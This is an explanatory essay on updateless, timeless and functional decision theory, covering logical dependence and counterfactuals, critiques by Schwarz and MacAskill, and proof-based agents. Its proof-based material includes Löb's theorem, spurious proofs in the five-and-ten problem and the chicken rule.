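The copying problem also has four policies, and two of them win. In one, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and the other does the reverse. Because the two are equally good, the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first winning policy on its list. Both copies run the same code, so they go through the same list in the same order and settle on the same policy. Each copy then looks up the answer for its own number, so if they settled on the first policy, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently and get nothing, so tie-breaking is a straightforward fix only when the agents share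 their code and their preferences.

A comment under Dai's original post had already suggested something similar. With enough time and computing power, the agent's creator could write a giant table listing the best output for every input the agent might receive. Under this proposal, the agent should return whatever that table would list for the input it gets.

### McAllister's notation

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister states both versions in a common notation, which shows where they differ. Both start with a sequence of world programs, a set of possible inputs X, a set of possible outputs Y, and a utility function U. E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and M is the mathematical intuition. For UDT 1.1, the programmer must also specify a set of functions f from inputs to outputs that contains every policy the agent might be following, for all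 it knows.

| | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical intuition | M(X, Y, E): the probability of E if the agent returns Y on input X | M(f, E): the probability of E if the agent follows f |
| Expected utility | EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E) | EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) |
| Response to input X | the Y with the highest EU_X(Y) | f*(X), where f* has the highest EU(f) |

The sums run over all lists E. Since the values of M are probabilities, they must add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y in the first version and for each f in the second.

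In the button problem with q = 0.8, if a UDT 1.0 agent presses red, M assigns a probability of 0.8 to its having pressed red twice and 0.2 to its having pressed each button once. Under UDT 1.1, if the agent's policy is to always press red, M assigns "red twice" a probability of 1. M now includes only the agent's uncertainty about the world, and no longer its uncertainty about its own other choices.

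McAllister points out that M needs only enough information to assign the probabilities, not the full source code of the world programs. McAllister also observes that the search for f* doesn't use the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

This notation also lets a UDT 1.0 agent win the copying game if the programmer picks M carefully. Suppose M gives copy 1 the belief that copy 2 will answer B whatever happens, and gives copy 2 the belief that copy 1 will answer A. Copy 1 then answers A, copy 2 answers B, and both beliefs are correct. But the opposite pair of beliefs would work just as well, and nothing in the problem favours either pair. The programmer has solved the puzzle and written the solution into M, which is supposed to be a general method for problems nobody has solved for the agent.

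### The number of policies

UDT 1.1 needs a great deal of computation because an agent with two possible actions and n possible observations has 2ⁿ policies to compare. Ten observations give 1,024 policies, which a computer can easily evaluate. A hundred give about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer evaluating a billion policies per second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

A hundred observations is very few, because each set of memories counts as a different observation. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals each day for ten days, remembers them all, and chooses between two actions each day. It could face any of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations, so it has more than 10⁶¹⁵ policies. An agent using UDT 1.0 would compare only two actions on each of the ten days, though each comparison might be difficult because it involves guessing what the agent would do in all the other situations.

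A cleverer search would help only if the problem had structure to exploit. For example, if a predictor pays out for exactly one policy, learning that a particular policy fails gives the agent no hint about which of the others succeeds.

If there is no limit on how long an observation can be, the number of policies is infinite, and UDT 1.1 requires an infinite number of sums. Demski prefers UDT 1.0 partly to avoid conditioning on infinite policies. Demski also thinks a powerful agent can't feasibly be built by settling all its responses in one computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. UDT 1.0 allows this because it takes one observation at a time and lets the agent be uncertain about how it will respond to the others. But returning to UDT 1.0 brings back the button problem, and Demski's results about UDT 1.0 hold only for agents that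 don't face coordination problems of that kind.

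## What does it mean for the world to depend logically on a policy?

Both versions of UDT use the mathematical intuition to work out what would change under different outputs of the agent's program, and compare the results. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai divides these changes into two kinds. When a program calls the agent's code S, the differences that S's output makes to the rest of the run are computational consequences. Logical consequences occur in programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine S′ whose output is mathematically related to S's output. They are the changes in those programs when S's output changes.

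S′ needn't match S completely. It might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on some inputs but not others. Suppose S chooses among 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a predictor works out only the first bit. Returning 10 instead of 00 changes the prediction, but returning 01 doesn't. In a counterfactual mugging, a predictor whose program agrees with S only on the input "heads" is as good as a perfect one, because no other answer affects the payout.

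Logical dependence is the relation in which the output of one computation determines something about another by mathematics alone. Yudkowsky and Soares use a broader term, subjunctive dependence, which also covers ordinary causal dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays, the scribe's note depends on the calculator in both senses. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, since the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

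### Two calculators

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who uses causal graphs already needs something like logical dependence. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Under the rules of these graphs, if neither of two variables causes the other, an observer who knows all their common causes and none of their common effects should learn nothing about one from the other. For example, suppose copies of a letter are in two sealed envelopes, one on Mars and one on Venus. Opening one envelope tells an observer about the other only if the observer didn't read the letter before it was copied.

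In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an observer fully examines two calculators before they leave for Mars and Venus. Both are set to multiply 123 by 456, and the observer hasn't worked out the answer. The observer knows every physical cause that the machines share, so the two displays should be independent. But when the machine on Venus shows 56,088, the observer learns what the machine on Mars will show.

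Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) uses bets to show what an observer would lose by treating two calculators' displays as independent. One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, and both multiply 678 by 987. The observer knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two equally likely.

| Bet | Value if the displays must match | Value if they are independent |
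|---|---|---|
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 | $0 | $25 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 | $2.10 | about $1.58 |

A sensible person wouldn't pay 10 cents for the first bet but would happily pay $2 for the second. To get these answers from a causal graph, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with arrows to both displays. People can learn the node's value only from something that computes it, such as a calculator or a person with a pencil. Yudkowsky uses the node to represent the observer's uncertainty, not to claim that an abstract product physically affects the machines. An observer who knew every logical consequence of their own beliefs wouldn't need it.

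The same argument applies when the computation is a decision. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a human mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. an experimenter copies Andy, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An outsider who had inspected Andy's entire state at 7 a.m. would still expect Andy and the copy to make the same choice. The outsider's graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to both choices.

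Yudkowsky then uses this to argue against causal decision theory (CDT). Bob, a CDT agent, watches a thousand games and learns to infer what is in the opaque box from what each player takes. When he plays, he treats his own act as if nothing had caused it, so he infers nothing about the box from it. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

A causal theorist can answer, as Yudkowsky also does, that we find out what would happen if Bob took one box by imagining that an outside force the predictor didn't foresee presses the one-box button for him. The box would then be empty. Bob can therefore use the extra node to predict other players and still refuse to use it when he chooses. Yudkowsky accepts that drawing the node doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of choosing. The calculator example shows that an observer's uncertainty has to cover computations, but it takes a further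 argument to show that an agent should choose as if it were setting a computation's output.

### Setting the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory takes that further step. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2009, condenses the theory into one instruction, which is to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. As a formula, the agent picks the action A that maximises

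Σₒ U(o) · P(this computation yields A □→ o | rest of the universe)

The symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, the agent removes the arrows leading into the node for its computation, sets that node to A, and recalculates everything downstream. A CDT agent does the same with the node for its physical act. Andy's choice, the copy's choice, and the contents of the box are all downstream of the computation, so they change together.

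The agent has to remove the incoming arrows to avoid a bad inference. Suppose it has seven actions, A₁ to A₇, where Aₙ is worth n. It has already valued A₇ at 7 and now considers A₆. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it infers that if it picks A₆, then A₆ must be worth at least 7, when A₆ is actually worth 6. Cutting the arrows prevents the agent from reasoning backwards like this, from its output to the reasons that would have produced it. It also keeps an agent from treating its decision to smoke as evidence of a lesion.

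Functional decision theory uses the same procedure with different notation. Let P be the agent's beliefs, G its graph of what depends on what, x its observation and V the utility it gets. Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory's choice as the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here "FDT(P, G, x)" names a node in the agent's model. The agent can use the name without knowing the node's value, just as a UDT 1.0 agent can use π before it knows its own policy. Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all implementations of the function change together in the situations the agent imagines.

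In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" gives the opaque box a 0.99 chance of being full, and setting it to "both boxes" gives it a 0.01 chance. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for EDT. In the smoking lesion case, no arrow runs from the function to the lesion, so the agent's choice doesn't change the chance of cancer, and smoking is better by 1,000. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither standard theory allows.

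Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an agent would not change its mind at the last moment, even once it knows that it takes one box and is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. To evaluate taking the other box as well, the agent would set the node to "both boxes", and in that imagined situation the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty.

The theories also differ in what they do with observations:

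| Theory | What the agent sets | What changes with it | What an observation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | its physical act | the effects of the act | updates the agent's beliefs |
| TDT | the output of its computation | every instance of the computation, and their effects | updates the agent's beliefs, but the agent recalculates anything that depends on its output |
| FDT | the output of its decision function for x | everything that depends on that output | tells the agent which output to set |

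Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, but they use a simpler version in their paper because both versions give the same results in their examples.

A predictor can share the agent's node without running an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions. Similarly, a predictor can skip any step that provably makes no difference to the agent's answer. If the predictor is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws a probabilistic arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc and doubts that such graphs are a good way to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

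This assumes that the agent has the right graph. Gary Drescher, whose own theory Yudkowsky was discussing in 2009, worried that Yudkowsky had postulated the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by drawing the arrows that produce it. Yudkowsky replied that the calculator example needs the node anyway. But that doesn't tell an agent how to find such nodes in an unfamiliar world. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding them perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

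### Programs without parameters

In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov argues that the problem statement should not specify this dependence, because an agent told how the world depends on its action may overlook other ways its decision matters. Nesov shows this with three programs for Newcomb's problem, the first of which is by Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor. The agent's program, agent(), returns 1 for one box and 2 for both. Each world program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box unless the prediction is 2, adds the other box's $1,000 if the action is 2, and returns the total.

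| World program | Where the prediction comes from | Where the action comes from |
|---|---|---|
| world() | agent() | agent() |
| world2() | agent2() | agent() |
| world3(action) | agent2() | the parameter "action" |

world() is a constant program whose code completely determines its output. Its two calls to agent() look like a variable that the agent controls, but agent() takes no inputs, so a programmer could replace each call with the code of agent(), and then nothing in world() would look like a variable.

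In world2(), the predictor uses agent2(), which computes the same output as agent() but generally has quite different code. An agent that searches world2() for its own code finds only the place where it decides whether to take the $1,000. It would conclude that it controls its action but not the prediction.

A reader of Nesov's post proposed replacing the calls to agent() with each possible action in turn, running the program, and choosing the action that pays most. This works for world(), which returns $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2. It fails for world2() because the replacement leaves agent2() unchanged, so action 2 always appears to pay $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and because agent2() has predicted this, the program returns $1,000.

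The third program, world3(), makes this mistake more tempting because it names a control variable. Its possible results are:

| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| world3(1) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| world3(2) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The parameter is the output of agent(), which always equals the output of agent2(), so only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 results can occur. Anyone who treats the parameter as the only thing the agent controls will instead compare the results within a column and find that 2 is always better. Nesov fixes this by substituting agent() for the parameter, which turns world3() into world2(), a program without parameters. The agent then has to work out from the code everything that depends on its decision.

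Nesov argues that an agent can control a program whose output is already fixed, because the agent doesn't know that output. The agent usually can't work out in advance whether "agent() = 1" is true either, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. Suppose it learns that if agent() = 1 then world2() = 1,000,000, and that if agent() = 2 then world2() = 1,000. It then has a reason to return 1, and doing so determines what world2() returns. Slepnev had already shown that a program could find such implications by searching for proofs.

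Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent doesn't act on the world from any one location. It has control wherever something follows from its decision, and part of its task is to discover where that is. The agent also doesn't need a list of counterfactual worlds or utilities for them, because it cares only about the actual output of the world program. The alternatives appear as the "then" parts of its if-then statements.

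### Conditioning on one's own output

Nesov counts UDT as a case of ambient control because Dai's algorithm also has to discover what depends on its output. In LessWrong's statement of UDT, the agent does this by conditioning on its own output instead of cutting arrows in a causal graph. At first, it was not settled whether UDT would set a node or condition on a claim. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (August 2009), Yudkowsky presumed that UDT would use a causal graph for each possible universe.

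An agent that conditions doesn't need to know which way the arrows point. In world2(), it is enough that agent() and agent2() return the same output, since conditioning on one then changes the probabilities for the other. But conditioning allows the error that Yudkowsky's surgery was meant to prevent. If the agent believes that it always picks the best action, it will treat "I return A₆" as evidence that A₆ is the best.

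Conditioning also fails when an agent is certain of its output. P(o | a) is usually defined as the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. The agent gives every other output a probability of zero, so conditioning on any of them means dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some supporters of FDT would like a version that conditions on logical facts. They don't use one themselves because nobody has formally defined conditional probabilities that work with false logical sentences. Their own version avoids this problem but requires a graph that nobody knows how to construct.

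### Suppositions that mathematics rules out

Whether the agent cuts or conditions, it has to consider what would follow if it returned outputs that it doesn't return. Each of these suppositions is mathematically false, like the claim that 123 times 456 is 56,089. Claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted theory of them.

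Yudkowsky accepts that a TDT agent imagines an inconsistent world for every option except the one it takes. He defends this on the grounds that the agent doesn't yet know which worlds those are. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, and an agent that hasn't finished deciding is in a similar position. Yudkowsky argues that the same defence isn't available to a CDT agent, which imagines Andy taking one box while Andy's copy takes two, even though it knows that both run the same computation.

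Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about the twin prime conjecture being false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because it only needs to judge how things like predictions would change if its own output changed. Yudkowsky and Soares still regard the lack of a satisfactory account as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

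This defence is weakest for an agent that understands itself. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent that is clever enough to follow the reasoning in Newcomb's problem is almost certain that it will take one box. Unlike a mathematician facing an unproved conjecture, the agent has little doubt about the answer, but its choice still depends on a judgement about what would happen if it took both boxes.

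Schwarz (2018), who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises several objections to it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and accept whatever they can derive from it. For example, they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way about taking both boxes could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain $1,000,000, and that it would contain a round square.

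An FDT agent with a graph avoids this because it doesn't derive everything that follows from its supposition. It sets the value of one node, recalculates the nodes downstream and leaves the rest of mathematics unchanged. The difficulty then lies in constructing the graph, because someone must decide which mathematical facts are downstream of a false one.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still be probabilities. The laws of probability require an agent that is certain of some claims to be certain of everything they entail. An agent that stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing a false output violates this requirement, because basic arithmetic entails a different output. The problem isn't specific to FDT, since a person who thinks that 678 times 987 is equally likely to be 669,186 or 669,168 violates the same requirement. But Yudkowsky and Soares had appealed to a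 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to show that FDT is a proper form of expected utility theory. As Schwarz notes, that theorem assumes coherent probabilities, so it doesn't apply to agents that violate the requirement, however common they are.

It is also unclear how far a supposition about a function extends. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If an agent supposes that FDT recommends something else in the first problem, may it still assume B′ in the second? If not, it could choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem. UDT 1.1 partly answers this, because each policy it considers specifies the agent's response to every observation, but it has no rule for what to assume about other programs that resemble the agent's.

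### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", with no need to suppose anything mathematically false. Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition could have been true. Schwarz offers it as a repair to FDT, but he does not accept the repaired theory, since he would still take both boxes.

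An ordinary causal graph is enough to carry out this idea. The graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem includes a node for the agent's predisposition, which affects both its act and the prediction. A CDT agent sets the act and leaves the predisposition alone. If it set the predisposition instead, treating that node as its policy, the prediction would change too, and the agent would take one box without having to imagine any false mathematics.

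Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other decision function f instead of its actual function d. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the output of d. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which is another false mathematical supposition.

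This objection has less force if the predictor learned about the agent by examining it. If the agent had been running f all along, the predictor would have examined f, and its prediction would have matched. The objection is stronger when the agent has no connection to whatever resembles it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on opposite sides of the universe that independently discover arithmetic and build calculators, or arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species had been a different kind of agent, the other species would have been the same. Under FDT the two species' choices still vary together, but under Schwarz's alternative they don't. Choosing between the two suppositions therefore requires deciding whether a match with no shared history should count as dependence.

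Schwarz gives an example against counting every match. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children and be miserable. If he instead supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice is unchanged, and he has no reason to make himself miserable.

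A reader objected that the story is impossible. If the father was bound to choose as the son does, so was the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children and therefore had none. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that father and son were likely to choose alike, in which case the story is consistent.

The alternative has a drawback for the agent in Dai's original setting, which can read its own source code. To suppose that it is a different kind of agent, it must suppose that its code differs from the code it reads. This is also false, although not mathematically impossible. Schwarz uses a similar point to defend CDT against the charge that it needs impossible suppositions too. When causal theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine a world in which the agent's decision function returns "one box". In Andy's case, they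 could suppose that the program making the choice at 8 a.m. differs from the one the experimenter copied at 7 a.m., which is mathematically possible.

### Which processes run the same algorithm?

William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which things depend on the agent's computation. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the machines run different algorithms. If it has the opposite meaning abroad, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that nothing about the machines themselves settles which is the case. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and so is what an FDT agent should do.

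Dai's account of logical consequences suggests a reply, because it doesn't require the two algorithms to be the same. The output of one only has to settle something about the output of the other. Somebody who knows how the foreign calculator displays answers can work out the ordinary calculator's answer from the foreign one's display, whatever the minus sign means. Likewise, the output of a predictor that writes "2" for one box and "1" for both still depends on the agent's choice.

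MacAskill also expects the opposite problem, that too many things will count as running the agent's algorithm. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping links its physical states to the computational states, and there are very many mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice, even though this is clearly irrelevant to what it should do. A defender could require that the agent be able to learn something about the economy from its own output. A mapping that someone can construct only after working out what both processes do would fail this test. But this makes dependence relative to what the agent can work out, and the defender would still need to say how much working out is allowed.

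Other predictors don't compute anything like the agent's decision. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor looks only at the agent's nationality. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent would treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. A predictor only has to be a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and most ways of predicting people are closer to this than to a simulation, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems. Demski suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result. MacAskill thinks accepting it would remove much of the reason for the theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

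The smoking lesion case counts against MacAskill's argument. Nationality, like the lesion, was in place before the agent deliberated and doesn't respond to its reasoning, and most people who think you should take one box also think you should smoke. Yudkowsky makes a related point about a version of the case in which a gene causes both gum chewing and throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against abscesses. If everyone read the research and reasoned causally, everyone would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. Similarly, if Scottish and English agents all followed FDT, nationality would stop predicting their choices, because the correlation holds only among people who decide in some other way.

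MacAskill's last objection to this notion of dependence is that it has no sharp boundary, although the theory seems to need one. If a physical process made people take one box and also caused money to appear in the opaque box, an FDT agent would treat it like the lesion and take both boxes. But if the process were changed in tiny steps until it became a sophisticated predictor, FDT would have to switch to recommending one box at some step. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small physical change could affect what is rational.

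The switch is less strange if dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the amount by which the agent's output changes the probability that the opaque box is full. With the usual prizes, taking one box is better by 1,000,000d − 1,000, so the agent should switch when d passes 0.001. At d = 0.001 the two choices are equally good, and a small change in the process makes only a small difference to their values. Yudkowsky's arrow with a probability attached allows for such degrees, but he gives no general way to calculate them. An EDT agent would count the whole correlation between its choice and the money towards d. An FDT agent has to separate the part that depends on its computation from the rest, and MacAskill's series of cases shows how hard that is without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

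## How can an agent prove what its actions influence?

Dai's algorithm needs a mathematical intuition, but nobody has a theory of logical counterfactuals from which to build one. An agent that can read the code of its world might be able to use ordinary proofs instead. If it proves "if I return 1, the world returns $1,000,000", it has found something that depends on its choice, without anyone having to draw a graph or mark where a predictor copies it. Vladimir Slepnev worked out a design of this kind in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010).

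### Slepnev's proof-searching agent

Slepnev's agent can read its own code, agent(), and the code of its world program, world(). It chooses in three steps:

1. It checks every proof up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express claims about what programs do.
2. It collects all the theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
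3. It returns the action a that goes with the largest u.

Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem has three lines:

1. Set box1 to 1,000.
2. Set box2 to 0 if agent() = 2, and otherwise to 1,000,000.
3. Return box2, and add box1 if agent() = 2.

If agent() = 2, line 2 puts nothing in the opaque box and line 3 returns 0 + 1,000, so world() = 1,000. If agent() = 1, line 2 puts 1,000,000 in the box and line 3 adds nothing, so world() = 1,000,000. Both theorems have short proofs that don't use the source code of agent(). The agent finds the proofs, compares the two sums and takes one box.

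Proofs also work in Nesov's world2(), where the predictor runs different code. If the agent can prove that the predictor's output matches its own, it can derive the same two theorems and take one box. Nesov's ambient control requires this inference.

These agents receive no observations, so a policy is a single action and there is nothing to update on. Demski now prefers the name "proof-based decision theory" for designs like this because updatelessness isn't central to them. These designs are attempts to solve the other half of the problem, logical dependence.

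### Why each untaken action seems to have one consequence

The agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and in standard logic a false premise implies anything. "If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000" is therefore true, and if the agent proved this, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev argues that the agent won't prove two different results for the same action. Suppose it did so for action 2. Since world() returns only one number, the agent could combine the proofs to show that agent() isn't 2. It could then prove that action 2 yields any sum, including one above $1,000,000, so it would return 2 after proving that it doesn't. PA would then prove a contradiction. If PA is consistent and the search is long enough to include the combined proof, the agent therefore finds only one result for each action. The options it rejects look like coherent possible worlds, although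 they are mathematically impossible.

One reader wondered why the agent couldn't follow this argument itself, prove that it returns 1, and so refute "agent() = 2". The argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A more direct way to prove that agent() = 1 is to run the program and write down every step. But that record would include the whole search, so it is longer than any proof the agent checks.

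Another reader showed that Dai's mathematical intuition module must do more than give high probabilities to true statements. Suppose a world pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, but the module assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 implies $1" and "action 2 implies $5". The agent relies on these statements and takes action 2, which gets it $995 less than action 1 would have. Yet both statements are true, the first because its premise is false.

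The length limit is also a problem. Slepnev points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that the limit is arbitrary because nothing in the world program determines it. If it is too low, the agent misses the useful proofs. Without a limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop, and it may stop at a theorem with a false premise before it reaches the one it needs.

### Löb's theorem

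The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that shows how such a theorem can mislead the agent. Let □φ mean "PA proves φ", and let ⊢ stand for "proves". For any statement φ:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

In words, if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ. This is surprising because the condition seems weak. Anyone who trusts PA thinks that whatever it proves is true, but PA can prove this only for statements it proves anyway. If φ is a contradiction, the condition amounts to PA proving its own consistency, so Gödel's theorem is a special case.

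The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". Suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves that it proves ψ, and by combining the two it proves φ. By assumption, φ is true if PA proves it. So if PA proves ψ, then φ is true, which is equivalent to ψ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it does prove ψ, and therefore φ.

### The five-and-ten problem

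Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. It searches for proofs about the result of each action, stops once it has proved one result for each, and takes the action with the better proven result. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this agent can end up with the $5.

1. The agent proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $5.
2. Suppose that PA proves F. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. From this it can prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the premise is false.
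3. Suppose that the agent comes across this proof before the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, so F is true.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves □F → F.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent takes the $5.

Every step in this reasoning is valid. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, and that theorem is true only because the agent turns down the $10. Researchers call such a theorem a spurious counterfactual.

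Step 3 works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent finds proofs. If it always worked, the same reasoning would let PA prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that searches for proofs.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives a related example in which a separate program supplies the agent with proofs. The agent checks each proof and takes an action if the proof validly shows that it is best. Let X be the statement "taking the $5 yields $5, and doing anything else yields at most $5". The program searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. If X is provable, the agent receives the proof and takes the $5. The first half of X is then true by the rules of the game, and the second half is true because the agent does nothing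 else. So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore loses $5 even though it checked the proof correctly.

The supplier in this example is malicious, but Slepnev warns that a programmer could build a bad supplier by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof that the $10 is better has to cover that computation, while the spurious proof can leave it out and stay short. A program that looks first at actions likely to have shorter proofs might then find the spurious one.

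### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a rule that prevents the five-and-ten failure. Before comparing any results, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule would make the agent take the $10. A proof of F would therefore make F false, so the Löb argument would fail.

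*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines this rule with an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. By asking about a program that searches for a particular proof, the agent can find out whether the proof exists, so it no longer needs a length limit. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that it won't take some action, take that action.
2. For each action a, find a value u for which PA proves "if I take a, the world returns u". Give up if there is no such value for some action.
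3. Take the action with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the world's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, the two values would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the correct values and takes one box. More generally, whenever PA proves that an action is optimal, the agent takes it.

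No computer can run this algorithm, because no program can decide whether any given program stops. The agent also gives up if it can't prove a value for some action. A reader suggested giving such actions the value zero, but Slepnev was reluctant to call the result optimal, since these actions often arise in games between players in different positions. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

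A less drastic way to keep every action possible is to assume that the agent occasionally acts at random. Another reader suggested this to Slepnev, who replied that in Newcomb's problem it works only if the agent and the copy inside the predictor randomise together. Suppose instead that each independently has a 2% chance of tossing a coin to decide, and otherwise takes two boxes. If the agent takes one box, there is still a 99% chance that the copy took two. One-boxing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, so the agent keeps taking both boxes.

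### Choosing the order of the search

Benson-Tilsen investigates whether a well-chosen search order could replace the chicken rule. In this model, the agent works down a list of possible payoffs for each action. At each payoff, it asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action yields that payoff, and it records the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

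If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it proves every payoff for that action, so the agent records whichever payoff is first on the list. Otherwise, it records the true payoff. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry on each list. Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem:

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | What the agent takes |
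|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | the $5 |
| $20 | $0 | the $5 |
| $5 | $10 | the $10 |
| $0 | $3 | the $10 |

In the last row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent won't take the $5, so the agent records a payoff of $0 for taking it.

To guarantee the best payoff whatever the true payoffs are, every list must begin with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity if there is no highest. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would record the maximum for that action and have every reason to take it. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, which is why Benson-Tilsen writes that playing chicken is the only way to win. The result applies to agents of this design with a halting oracle and a finite number of actions, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and PA can prove each action's payoff. Benson-Tilsen later extended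 it to a wider class of agents and found that any agent in that class that always does best in simple worlds must play chicken.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches this way. It starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that PA proves would lead to it. If there is none, it moves on to the next best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

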